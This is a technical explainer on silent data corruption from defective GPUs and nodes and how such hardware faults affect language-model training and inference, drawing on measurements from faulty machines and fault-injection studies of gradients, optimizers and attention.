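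An error that returns only with certain inputs is therefore not necessarily a software bug or something the model has learned.

### How often a defective chip errs

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defect caused an error by replaying the workload that had first revealed it and calculating the share of replays with a wrong result. The rate ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. An engineer would find the worst of these GPUs on the first try but could test the mildest for weeks without seeing an error. The chips' own monitoring didn't reveal any of the defects, because the performance counters, the internal error reports, and the ECC counts and temperatures mentioned earlier all looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

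A faulty chip can give different wrong answers to the same calculation. Lei and colleagues repeated one operation about 920,000 times with identical inputs on a GPU with a fault in matrix multiplication. The correct value at the affected position was −8.58 × 10^20. The GPU usually returned it, but occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They estimate the error rate at about two in a billion, which must refer to individual values rather than whole operations, since 920,000 repetitions would otherwise have produced no errors. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors disappeared in some ranges.

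A defect can also go away for a while. Diagnostic software had reported a memory fault on one of ByteDance's GPUs, but after a restart the GPU passed every offline test. A month later AEGIS detected it corrupting data again, and the diagnostic software reported the same memory fault. An engineer who tested this GPU just after the restart would have ruled out the hardware and looked for the cause in the software or the model.

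### Two faults traced to their source

In two of the AEGIS cases, engineers traced the errors to a specific part of the chip. The GPU that made regularly spaced errors in a large table of results had a fault in its matrix circuits. Most of the errors came in groups of four neighboring values, and the groups recurred at fixed distances along both rows and columns, which suggested a single broken part. A GPU contains many copies of the same block of arithmetic circuits, called execution units. The engineers added an instruction to identify which unit had computed each wrong value, and found that it was always unit 94.

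They then found that unit 94 made errors only when it ran the instruction that multiplies small matrices and adds up the products. The unit's other arithmetic circuits gave correct results with the same inputs. The instruction took bfloat16 inputs, so this GPU failed at the kind of calculation that all four GPUs in the table above performed correctly.

The pattern probably arose because the GPU divides a large table into blocks and assigns them to its execution units in a fixed order, so the blocks computed by unit 94 came up at regular intervals. The location of the errors therefore depended on how the chip assigned the work, not on what the numbers represented in the model.

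In the other case, described earlier, a fault in the GPU's main memory changed one bit of a 32-bit number between the forward pass and the backward pass, and error correction did not respond. Lei and colleagues print the number before and after the change, but with only 31 of its 32 binary digits. If the last digit is missing, the flip hit the lowest exponent bit and doubled the value, from about −0.92 to −1.83. If the missing digit is a zero at the front, the flip hit the highest fraction bit and raised a value of about 2.6 × 10^19 by 35%. Doubling is more likely, because numbers near 1 are much more common in a neural network than numbers that large.

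Either way, the corrupted value looked ordinary, so a check for infinities or extreme numbers would not have caught it. AEGIS detected it only because the training software calculated a result from that value twice, and the two results did not match exactly.

### Training the same model on faulty and healthy machines

These examinations show how chips fail, but not what the failures do to a model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* studies those effects on 15 faulty nodes (servers with several AI accelerators each) from a cloud provider. All 15 had failed the provider's tests, which include stress tests and a small training run with known correct results. Some were healthy at first and began to fail after customers had used them for training.

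The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using the same data. Two healthy machines can produce slightly different results, because rounding makes the sum of many numbers depend on the order of addition. The researchers avoided this by using a compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) that kept the order fixed. All 15 healthy nodes then gave identical results down to the last bit, so any difference on a faulty node had to come from its hardware.

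Errors build up from layer to layer. If a node makes a mistake in the third layer of a model, the fourth layer receives a wrong input and produces a wrong output even if the hardware works correctly from then on. To separate new errors from the consequences of old ones, the researchers copied correct values from the healthy node to the faulty node at chosen points.

| Level of the test | What they compared | What they corrected on the faulty node | Model |
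|---|---|---|---|
| Single calculations | output of each attention and feed-forward block | the output, after every block | 16 layers, about 4 billion weights |
| One training step | gradient | the weights, after every step | 32 layers, about 8 billion weights |
| Whole run | loss and weights | nothing | 32 layers, about 8 billion weights |

(A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, after attention has combined information from different tokens.) The healthy node ran all the comparisons because the faulty node might have made errors in those too.

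### Errors in single calculations

For each block, the researchers measured the mismatch frequency, the share of output values that were different on the faulty node:

mismatch frequency = number of differing values / total number of values

Three of the 15 nodes showed no mismatch in this test. Among the other 12, the frequency of mismatches, averaged over the model's layers and the training run, varied widely. On Node 11, the worst, 2.9% of the values coming out of the attention blocks were wrong. On Node 14, fewer than one in ten billion were wrong.

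The errors were spread unevenly over time. Nodes 7 and 14 computed everything correctly for most of the run, with occasional bursts of wrong values. On Nodes 10 and 11, mismatches spiked in the first few steps, which the researchers attribute to the heavier load during startup.

A second measure, mismatch severity, is the average size of the errors relative to the correct values. Its peak was below 0.02 on Node 15, the mildest of the 12, and almost 10^13 on Node 9. The large figures are less alarming than they seem, because a relative error can be huge when the correct value is close to zero, even if the wrong value is unremarkable. Also, very few values were affected on most nodes.

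### Errors in the gradient

What matters for training is whether these errors change the gradient. The researchers compared the gradient *g′* from the faulty node with the correct gradient *g* and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A ratio of 0.01 means the error is 1% as large as the gradient. For each node, the researchers report the highest ratio over the 2,500-step run.

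All 15 nodes showed some error in this test, including the three that had made none in the test of single calculations. The largest difference was 5.1%, again on Node 11. Half of the nodes stayed at or below 0.8%, and on Node 3 the difference was about 10^−15, far too small to matter in a single step.

A weight update that is off by a few percent would normally do little harm. But because the ratio is measured over the whole gradient, it could stay low even if an error concentrated in a few weights changed those weights considerably.

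### Weights that drift apart

In the last test of this series, the researchers stopped correcting the faulty nodes and let errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of training from scratch. The loss curves on all 15 faulty nodes were nearly identical to the healthy node's, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the faults. However, the weights moved steadily further from the healthy model's.

ByteDance's engineers saw a similar delay when they recorded intermediate values on defective GPUs. Wrong values appeared long before any difference in the loss, according to Zheng and colleagues. By the time a loss curve looks suspicious, the fault may have been affecting the weights for an unknown number of steps.

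The most informative finding is that most nodes drifted at similar rates, although their error frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude. If the faults themselves were pushing the weights apart, a node with many errors should have drifted much faster than a node with few. Node 13 matched the healthy node exactly for the first 450 steps. Then an error occurred, and its weights began to move away quickly as well.

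According to the researchers, a fault only triggers the divergence, and the training process amplifies it. After the first error, the two models have slightly different weights. At the next step, the two nodes therefore calculate different gradients, even if no further fault occurs. The weights then move in slightly different directions, which makes the next gradients differ more. How fast the gap grows depends mainly on how sharply the loss changes as the weights change. This is determined by the model, the data and the training settings, which were the same on every node. Further faults add a little to the gap, but it would grow without them.

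This account fits the evidence well, but the experiments did not include the most direct test of it, which would be to change one number once on a healthy node and see whether the weights drift at the same rate. Another weakness is that the error frequencies come from the test of single calculations, in which constant comparisons slowed the hardware and probably suppressed some faults. The nodes may therefore have differed less during the uncorrected run than the frequencies suggest, though their gradient errors also varied greatly.

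None of the models had converged after 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000. It is therefore safer to say that they had started on different training paths than to say, as the researchers do, that they were converging to different optima, meaning different sets of weights that work about equally well.

### Compared with a change of random seed

Models with different weights can still give the same answers, so the researchers tested how the faults affected a model's answers after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using each of the 15 faulty nodes and a healthy one. They then measured each model's accuracy on test questions and its disagreement, the percentage of questions on which its answer differed from that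 of the model trained on the healthy node.

To judge whether a disagreement of 5% is large, the researchers fine-tuned one more model per task on healthy hardware with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples. Developers generally regard this order as arbitrary, so the effect of changing it is a reasonable baseline for harmless variation.

The table gives the results as percentages. The figures for faulty nodes leave out two failed models from Node 6, which come up below.

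| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, new seed | Accuracy, faulty nodes | Disagreement, new seed | Highest disagreement, faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8 | 89.5 | 89.7–90.8 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| MathQA | 37.2 | 38.8 | 34.5–38.6 | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| ScienceQA | 84.2 | 87.9 | 84.2–88.3 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8 | 86.3 | 83.4–87.1 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 | 90.3 | 89.9–90.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
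| RACE | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.1–88.1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

On five of the six tasks, every faulty node, apart from the failures, changed fewer answers than the new seed did. Accuracy was also about the same as on the healthy node, and sometimes higher. Disagreement on MathQA is high throughout because the model got only 37% of the questions right, so many of its answers were probably close to guesses that small weight differences could change.

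ScienceQA is an exception to the paper's general statement that faults caused no more disagreement than a new seed. On that task, six faulty nodes changed more answers than the new seed did, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6%. But the researchers tried only one alternative seed on each task, and a different one might have changed 10% of the ScienceQA answers or 20%, so it is impossible to tell whether the faults did anything unusual there. Every faulty node was at least as accurate on ScienceQA as the healthy one.

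The individual results also support the idea that faults trigger a divergence and training amplifies it. In 28 of the 90 fine-tuning runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the one trained on healthy hardware, presumably because no fault occurred or none had a lasting effect. Where the answers differed, how much they differed depended more on the task than on the node. On RACE, a reading test, the models from 11 nodes disagreed with the healthy one on 6.4% to 7.0% of answers. These nodes included Node 11, which had made the most errors in the test of single calculations, and Node 15, which had made almost none.

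Other routine changes can also affect training more than a fault does. Moving a ByteDance training job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. A small difference between two models is therefore poor evidence of a hardware fault, and a developer need not worry more about a fault that has caused only a small difference than about the choice of seed.

### The models that failed

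By contrast, Node 6's models for CosmosQA and RACE got every test question wrong. On CosmosQA, a test of common-sense reading, the training loss jumped near the end of the run, leaving too little training for the model to recover. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes during fine-tuning on this task, but these came earlier, and both models recovered to an accuracy of 90.3%, close to the healthy model's 90.8%.

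A model that picked its answers at random would get some of them right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers. This fits the researchers' statement that loss spikes can fully corrupt the weights. A model that knew the correct answers and avoided them would also score zero, so the score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the loss spike makes damage a far better one.

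Nothing in the earlier tests marked Node 6 as especially dangerous. Only about two in a billion of its attention outputs had been wrong, and its gradient error had never exceeded 0.4%. On the other four tasks, it produced normal models. Node 11 made errors millions of times more often but never ruined a model. A machine's average error rate therefore seems a poor guide to the worst damage it can do. The timing of a single severe error, and the state of the training run when it happens, may matter more.

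### Unstable training and wider models

In a follow-up at Amazon Web Services, researchers tested which kinds of training are most vulnerable. They trained language models from scratch for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty nodes and again compared each run with an identical one on healthy hardware. With cautious settings, the faults had almost no effect on the result. The highest final loss on any faulty node was 0.17% above the healthy node's.

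The researchers then made the training less stable. In some runs they raised the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. At ten times the cautious rate, five nodes ended with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy node's, and training on one node diverged after a loss spike. In others they gave the optimizer a longer memory of past gradients, which makes it slower to adjust when they change. At the most extreme setting, six nodes ended with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy node's, and the highest was 3.1% above it.

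The high learning rate led to a lower loss on healthy hardware than either of the slower rates. A developer who tunes the settings for the best result could therefore make the run more sensitive to faults without knowing it.

Early training was more vulnerable than later training, at least at the high learning rate. When the researchers trained on a healthy node for 2,000 steps and then continued from that checkpoint on the faulty nodes, no node ended more than 0.05% worse. But with a different combination of settings, five nodes ended noticeably worse even though they started from a healthy checkpoint at 3,000 steps. The same stretch of training was smooth on healthy hardware.

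The effects of a fault also depended on the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. One node made errors when training a model with a width of 2,048 but not one with a width of 1,024. Another trained the standard model, with a width of 2,304, without errors. At 4,096, training looked much like that on the healthy node. At 6,144, the gradients had enormous spikes, the loss began to rise, and values turned into NaN. Wider models may keep the circuits busier or use parts of the chip that narrower ones do not. They may also produce more extreme numbers, which a fault can more easily turn into NaN. On the other 11 nodes, the final losses of wide models were no more than 0.13% above normal.

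The researchers skipped every step in which a NaN appeared, but training still diverged after about 1,500 steps. The NaNs were only the most visible errors, and the enormous gradients continued to damage the weights. Capping individual gradient values did not prevent the NaNs, although it reduced the effect of faults in some other experiments.

These results complicate the comparison with a random seed, because a fault that may be no worse than a new seed when training is stable can wreck a run that is already close to instability. The largest models are expensive to train, so their developers have reason to choose settings that make the model learn as fast as possible. Small experiments with more cautious settings could therefore underestimate the risk.

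### How far the results apply

Measuring the faults reduces how often they occur. Node 14 showed an error at every step when the researchers compared only the gradients, but very few errors in more than 4,000 steps when they compared the output of every block. Comparing every block requires extra communication, which leaves the accelerators idle part of the time, and a chip under less load makes fewer errors. When ByteDance's engineers added code to record intermediate values on two defective GPUs, the error rate also fell, but NaN values appeared that had not occurred before. The measured mismatch frequencies are therefore probably too low, and the most detailed measurements are the least representative of normal operation.

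The machines are also few and unusual. Faulty nodes are hard to obtain because operators repair them and put them back into service. The 15 in the original study had all failed the provider's tests, so a study like this would miss any defect subtle enough to pass them, and such defects are the most likely to remain in a production cluster. ByteDance's 23 GPUs are more representative in this respect, since more than half of them were found to be faulty during live training.

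Each model ran entirely on one faulty node, whereas a large training run might have one such node among thousands. Averaging the gradients across all the nodes would make a typical error negligible, though an enormous one could still matter. The experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary faults.

In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. The models had at most about 8 billion weights, and the runs were short, which gave faults fewer chances to occur when they would do the most harm. In the original study, the models trained from scratch processed about 2.6 billion tokens and never had a loss spike, but defective GPUs have caused such spikes in production, including in a set of repeated runs at ByteDance.

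The tests also recorded only losses, weights and answers to multiple-choice questions. None had a model write at length, hold a conversation or carry out a task with tools, so they would not have detected a change in its tone, willingness to refuse requests or conduct as an agent. The finding that most faults act like a new random seed applies to what the researchers measured, and a new seed can itself change behavior that a multiple-choice test doesn't capture.

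## Simulated faults during training

Faulty machines are scarce, and nobody can choose when or where they make an error. Most research on faults in training therefore relies on fault injection. Researchers alter a value during a training run on healthy hardware and compare the result with an otherwise identical run without the change. They know which number was wrong, can move the same error to another part of the model, and can repeat the experiment thousands of times. The drawback is that they have to decide in advance what a hardware fault looks like.

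Three studies in 2026 simulated hardware faults while training language models. In the largest, most of the faults did no lasting harm, but frequent or severe ones could make the final model worse or end the run.

### Levels of injection

The most realistic method is to simulate the chip's circuits. Engineers force one point in the chip's design to a wrong value and calculate the output. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023), a University of Chicago dissertation on hardware failures in neural networks, estimates that a million such experiments on a small image classifier would take 46,000 years with eight processor threads.

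A faster method injects errors into single instructions on a real GPU. Altenbernd and colleagues used a tool that flips a bit in the input of a matrix-multiply instruction just before the GPU runs it, then restores the bit afterward. The error spreads through the program as a real one would, but the researchers still choose which bit to flip.

The simplest method changes numbers in a tensor, the table of values that an operation in the model takes in or puts out. It works with any training software and adds little delay, but its results can mislead. The dissertation compared simple bit flips in software with errors derived from a circuit design, and found that the bit flips underestimated an accelerator's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. Those tests used networks that were already trained, mostly for images.

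Tyagi and colleagues combined circuit simulation with changes to tensors. They simulated stuck-at faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. One fault in a tensor core corrupted 3-by-3 patches of a table, always in the same bit, while a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row. The researchers kept only the patterns that the chip's own protections had missed and replayed them during training.

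| Study | Where the error enters | Models (number of weights) | Share of steps with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | tensors, with patterns from circuit simulation | GPT-2 (124 and 355 million) | 0.1% to 100% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | matrix-multiply instructions | LLaMA type (60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion) | 0.1% to 100% |
| Xia and colleagues | tensors, with four random bits flipped in each chosen value | SmolLM2 (135 million), NanoChat-GPT (124 million), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.1% or 1% for the two smaller models, about 100% for the two larger ones |

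Researchers also have to choose between many runs and long ones. Tyagi and colleagues made 7,664 complete training runs in about 11,500 hours of computing, or an hour and a half per run. They list an earlier study by Yu and colleagues (2025) with more than 300,000 runs in just over 5,000 hours, about a minute each. Runs that short can show whether a fault crashes training, but not whether the model slowly gets worse.

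### One corrupted gradient

A wrong gradient on one chip goes through three operations before it affects the model's weights: averaging across chips, clipping and the optimizer. Suppose a model has a million weights, each with a gradient of about 0.001, and trains on 1,000 GPUs. A fault on one GPU changes a single gradient to 10^9. After averaging, every GPU receives a value of about 10^6 for that weight, a billion times the normal size.

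Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

m_t = β1 × m_(t−1) + (1 − β1) × g_t

v_t = β2 × v_(t−1) + (1 − β2) × g_t²

It then changes the weight by

−η × m_t / √v_t

where η is the learning rate, and β1 and β2 determine how slowly the averages forget old gradients. (The full version also corrects the averages in early training and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

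An enormous gradient swamps both averages. The first becomes about (1 − β1) × g and the square root of the second becomes about √(1 − β2) × |g|. When Adam divides one by the other, the size of the gradient cancels out, and the weight moves by at most about

η × (1 − β1) / √(1 − β2)

With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the values Altenbernd and colleagues used, a gradient a billion times too large moves its weight by 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. With 0.9 and 0.95, as in the larger experiments by Xia and colleagues, it moves the weight by 0.45 times the learning rate. The first is only a few times as far as usual, and the second is less than usual.

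Adam's first average shrinks by only 10% per step, so the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction for a few dozen steps after the fault, by a total of about 32 learning rates with β2 = 0.999 and about 6 with β2 = 0.95. The weight then hardly moves, because Adam is still dividing by the huge second average. That average takes about 34,500 steps to return to normal with β2 = 0.999 and about 750 with β2 = 0.95.

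Clipping limits the total norm of the gradients, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the norm exceeds the limit, the software multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm. In the example, the fault raises the norm from 1 to about 10^6. If the limit is 1, clipping then divides every gradient by about a million.

The corrupted gradient falls to 1, which is still 1,000 times its normal size, so the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, as before. But the weight now takes about 6,900 steps to recover instead of 34,500. The gradients of the other 999,999 weights become a million times too small. Adam still moves those weights because its first average contains earlier gradients, but the step is about 10% shorter than the one before and uses almost nothing from the current batch of text, so the fault wastes that step's work on all 1,000 GPUs.

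A gradient above about 2 × 10^19 has a square too large for the 32-bit format, so the gradient norm becomes infinite. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that clipping then multiplies every gradient by zero, so the optimizer continues in its old direction. (If the gradient is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN instead.) When they turned clipping off, Adam's running average of squared gradients became infinite. Dividing by infinity made the updates zero, so the affected weights permanently stopped changing and training stalled.

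The limit on each weight's movement protects the model less when a fault corrupts many gradients at once. If thousands of weights each move by a few times the learning rate in the wrong direction, the model can get noticeably worse in a single step.

### Faults that training absorbs

Tyagi and colleagues judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. A perplexity of 28 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Perplexity differed by up to 1% between repeated runs without faults. Depending on the number format and model, 57% to 76% of runs with faults also ended within 1% of the normal value.

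The rate made a large difference. Faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity in any of the number formats, and degradation appeared only when faults struck at least 5% of steps. Altenbernd and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated one fault at different rates while training their smallest model for 1,000 steps:

| Steps with a fault | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
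| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

They had chosen a fault known to be harmful, which may be why a fault in one in 100 steps was enough to show a small effect. When they flipped each bit of a number in turn, flips in the sign, fraction and lower exponent bits made no noticeable difference to the loss.

These results suggest that training can repair a small disturbance if it has enough clean steps before the next one. The older experiments in *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* also suggest this. They consisted of more than 2.9 million injections into networks for image recognition, translation and other tasks, each simulating one brief bit flip in an accelerator. In 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the network, the fault had no significant effect on final accuracy. Most networks ended up slightly more accurate than without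 the fault, perhaps because a little noise can help a network generalize.

Models can also learn to tolerate constant errors. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights while randomly removing small blocks of numbers from their matrix multiplications. Above a certain size, larger models coped better than smaller ones. However, the simulated chip detected each error and replaced the affected products with zero, so the faults were not silent and the model never had to handle an enormous wrong number.

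### Faults that leave lasting changes

When Altenbernd and colleagues compared faults in different bits and kernels, every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, usually without a visible change in loss. Tyagi and colleagues saw the same effect and call it gradual drift. On real faulty machines, such drift mostly changed a model's answers no more than a new random seed did. Neither injection study made that comparison, so the drift they measured doesn't by itself show that a fault harmed the model.

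Other changes were clearly harmful. Altenbernd and colleagues trained their three models for 10,000 steps and injected a fault lasting one to five steps about once every 100 steps. With faults, the loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 in the smallest model, 3.37 instead of 3.25 in the middle one, and 3.34 instead of 3.26 in the largest. The models with faults were about as good as models trained without them had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

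A few runs did far worse without crashing. Tyagi and colleagues simulated a fault in every step of one group of float16 runs. The median perplexity was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54, but 5% of the runs ended above 192. Some of the damaged runs in the study never produced a NaN, and their loss settled at a higher level. An engineer without a healthy run for comparison might have blamed the data or the settings.

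The Chicago experiments offer an explanation for some of these lasting effects. In them, an error caused lasting damage only if it entered a value that carries over from one training step to the next, such as the optimizer's running averages in the example above. In the runs where accuracy slowly fell, these averages had reached between about 10^8 and 10^19 within the step in which the fault occurred. Engineers later saw the same slow decline in real data centers and traced it to faulty hardware.

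The running average inside batch normalization, a type of layer common in image networks, could also carry an error forward. An error there could lower accuracy on new data while accuracy on the training data stayed normal. Language models generally use other kinds of normalization, which keep no such average, so this failure probably doesn't apply to them.

### Faults that end the run

Training usually ends when infinities or NaNs spread through the model. Common training software therefore checks the loss at every step. If the loss is not finite, the software skips the update and halves the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients within the range of the number format. This works for occasional errors, but when they come too often, the scale collapses, the software skips most updates, and the model gets steadily worse.

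The number format affected how runs failed. These are the results for the smaller GPT-2 model, as percentages of runs:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

With FP8, a run almost always either recovered or crashed. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, but this is true only among runs that did not crash. FP8 therefore looks safest for avoiding a quietly damaged model, though float16 is preferable if the main goal is to finish the run. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, but this can't explain the result for bfloat16, whose range is much wider than float16's.

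The number of values each fault corrupted also mattered. Xia and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models from random weights and injected 813 faults over roughly the same number of steps. Both models finished with a loss only about 0.02 above normal when each fault corrupted ten values, but both runs diverged when each fault corrupted 100,000.

### Forward and backward passes

The three studies differ on which part of training is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass caused brief spikes but rarely raised the final loss. Faults in the backward pass caused most of the damage. The total gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity.

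Tyagi and colleagues divide the backward pass further. At each layer, the backward pass calculates one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, and passes the second gradient to the previous layer. Faults in the weight gradients did little harm. Faults in the input gradients and in the outputs of the forward pass were much worse, with crash rates of about 60% in comparable conditions.

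This is surprising, because only the weight gradients go directly into the stored model. Tyagi and colleagues explain that averaging across the 16 GPUs dilutes a wrong weight gradient and that the optimizer smooths it over several steps. However, the gradients that result from a wrong output are averaged and smoothed too. A more likely reason is that an error in a weight gradient affects only part of one layer, while a wrong output or input gradient can spread through all the layers the computation has yet to reach.

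The findings on the forward pass may differ because the two studies simulated different kinds of faults. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in the inputs of individual instructions, while Tyagi and colleagues replayed patterns that could corrupt a patch or a whole row. A larger error is less likely to disappear in later layers.

Xia and colleagues found that the effect of a forward fault depends on the component it hits. In attention, the model calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each token should draw on the others, then mixes the values in those proportions. Corrupted values caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded, while corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of the run. This is probably because attention converts the comparisons into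 shares that add up to 1, which hides the size of the error but still directs the model to the wrong tokens. The pattern held when the researchers changed the layer, the fault rate and the number of corrupted values, but they checked this on only one small model.

In the backward pass, the location of a fault mattered less than the size of the gradients, because a bit flip usually enlarges a small number. Xia and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and dividing them by the same factor before the update. When each fault corrupted ten values, this scaling alone removed 98% of the final loss difference in the Llama model and 95% in the Qwen model. Recalculating the queries and keys removed less than 10% in either model.

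About half of the injected faults were in the forward pass, which this scaling does not protect. The scaling still removed nearly all the damage, so faults in the backward pass must have caused most of it. This supports Altenbernd and colleagues, at least for faults that corrupt only a few values. It also suggests that errors in queries and keys, though the most lasting of the forward faults, contributed little to the total damage.

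### The finished models' behavior

None of these studies examined how a finished model behaves when someone uses it. Altenbernd and colleagues measured losses, weights and internal quantities such as the size of the gradients. McCourt and colleagues measured how well their models predicted unseen text.

Tyagi and colleagues also gave their larger GPT-2 model two language tests, one on filling in a missing word in a passage from a children's book and one on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered, or had looked normal throughout, scored somewhat lower on both tests than models trained without faults. This suggests that perplexity can miss some damage. But the researchers describe the normal variation between fault-free runs only for perplexity, so it is hard to tell how much of a small drop in accuracy is due to the faults.

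Xia and colleagues came closest to comparing what two models would write. They measured how often a model trained with faults and an otherwise identical model trained without them ranked the same token as the most likely next one. With ten corrupted values per fault, the two agreed on 94% of tokens for Llama and 93% for Qwen. They therefore differed on about one token in 16, which is enough to make two long answers diverge. Xia and colleagues report no figure for two fault-free models trained with different seeds, which might disagree just as often.

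These models were also early in training. The changes in loss and perplexity that Xia and colleagues report imply a perplexity of roughly 230, so the models still predicted text poorly. None of the three studies trained a model to follow instructions, refuse requests or use tools, so their results can't show whether a fault would alter such behavior.

### Realism of the rates and models

The injected faults were far more frequent than those in production. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rates as stress tests. In the 10,000-step runs, their largest model took 11.6 seconds per step on a single GPU, so one fault per 100 steps meant a fault about every 19 minutes. ByteDance's monitoring confirmed one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a rate about six million times lower.

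That comparison exaggerates the difference, because an incident in the ByteDance records can include many wrong results from the same defective GPU. The experiments are better understood as simulating a run that already includes such a GPU. The error rates of ByteDance's defective GPUs ranged from every replay of a workload to one replay in 100 million, so faults in 0.1% to 100% of steps are possible but correspond to the worse end of that range.

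The share of runs that recovered is therefore not the probability that a real training run would recover. Tyagi and colleagues assumed, based on earlier reliability reports, that most defects rarely cause errors, but they ran experiments across the whole range of error rates. If they had used mostly low rates, nearly all the runs would have ended with a normal perplexity.

The simulated faults are also approximations. Altenbernd and colleagues concentrated on exponent bits because these had the clearest effects, but exponent bits were the least likely to flip in Tung and colleagues' circuit simulation, so the injected faults were probably more harmful than typical real ones. Tyagi and colleagues used more realistic patterns, but still gave extra weight to single-bit flips and assumed that only one GPU was faulty.

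The effect of model size is harder to assess, because the largest model in the three studies had 1.3 billion weights, while the biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. In float16, 11.0% of runs with the smaller GPT-2 model and 13.8% with the larger one finished with a changed perplexity, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Large runs also dilute moderate errors more, because they spread the work over more chips. One faulty GPU among 16 contributes about 6% of the averaged gradient, compared with 0.01% among 10,000.

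## Simulated faults while a model answers

Fault injection takes much less compute on a trained model than on a training run, because each test needs only one answer. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults in about 4,800 GPU-hours, or one per 1.3 seconds of GPU time.

Most injected faults leave the answer unchanged. The others crash the program, turn the answer into gibberish, or produce a fluent answer with a mistake in it. The percentages below describe what happens once a fault has struck, not how often users receive corrupted answers.

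### How an error spreads through the layers

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a table of activations, with one row per token, by a table of weights:

y_ij = Σ_k x_ik × w_kj

Here *i* is the token and *j* is one of the output values for that token. A wrong weight w_kj enters y_ij for every token, so it corrupts all of column *j* of the output, while a wrong activation x_ik affects only row *i*.

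Sun and colleagues traced the effects of one wrong weight and one wrong activation. The weight corrupted a column, and the next layer spread the error to its entire output. The activation corrupted a single row, and a normalization step, which rescales each token's values to a standard size, then masked the error.

Attention reads the key-value cache again for every new token, so an error there can carry over to later tokens and last for the rest of the answer. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested this by flipping bits in the cache of three models. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, but the damage varied between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 of the cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

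Errors in the last few layers did slightly more harm than errors in earlier layers, probably because fewer layers remained to absorb them. In a 32-layer model called Phi, accuracy on ARC was 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 layers, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in any of the last three.

### From a wrong token to a wrong answer

In most of these experiments, the software always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the usual randomness, so researchers can compare a run with a fault to one without.

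When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error, whether from a fault or from ordinary rounding, is enough to change which one the software picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs or the number of requests processed together can alter the rounding in early tokens and lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought, even with greedy decoding.

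If the weights are intact, the model continues from a wrong token as it would if a person had made the same mistake in the prompt, because nothing marks the token as an error. The rest of the answer can therefore be fluent and consistent with the mistake.

Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Raymond was born 6 years before Samantha and had a son at the age of 23. Samantha is now 31, and the question is how many years ago the son was born. Without a fault, the model added 6 to 31 to get Raymond's age, 37, then subtracted 23 and gave the correct answer, 14. With a fault, it subtracted 6 from 31 instead of adding it, then correctly subtracted 23 from the resulting 25 and concluded that the son was born 2 years ago.

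The two answers diverged a few words before the sign. Without the fault, the model wrote that Raymond was 6 years older than Samantha, while with the fault it repeated the question's wording that he was born 6 years before her, which is also true. The fault may have changed only the wording, and the new wording may then have led the model to make an ordinary mistake with the sign.

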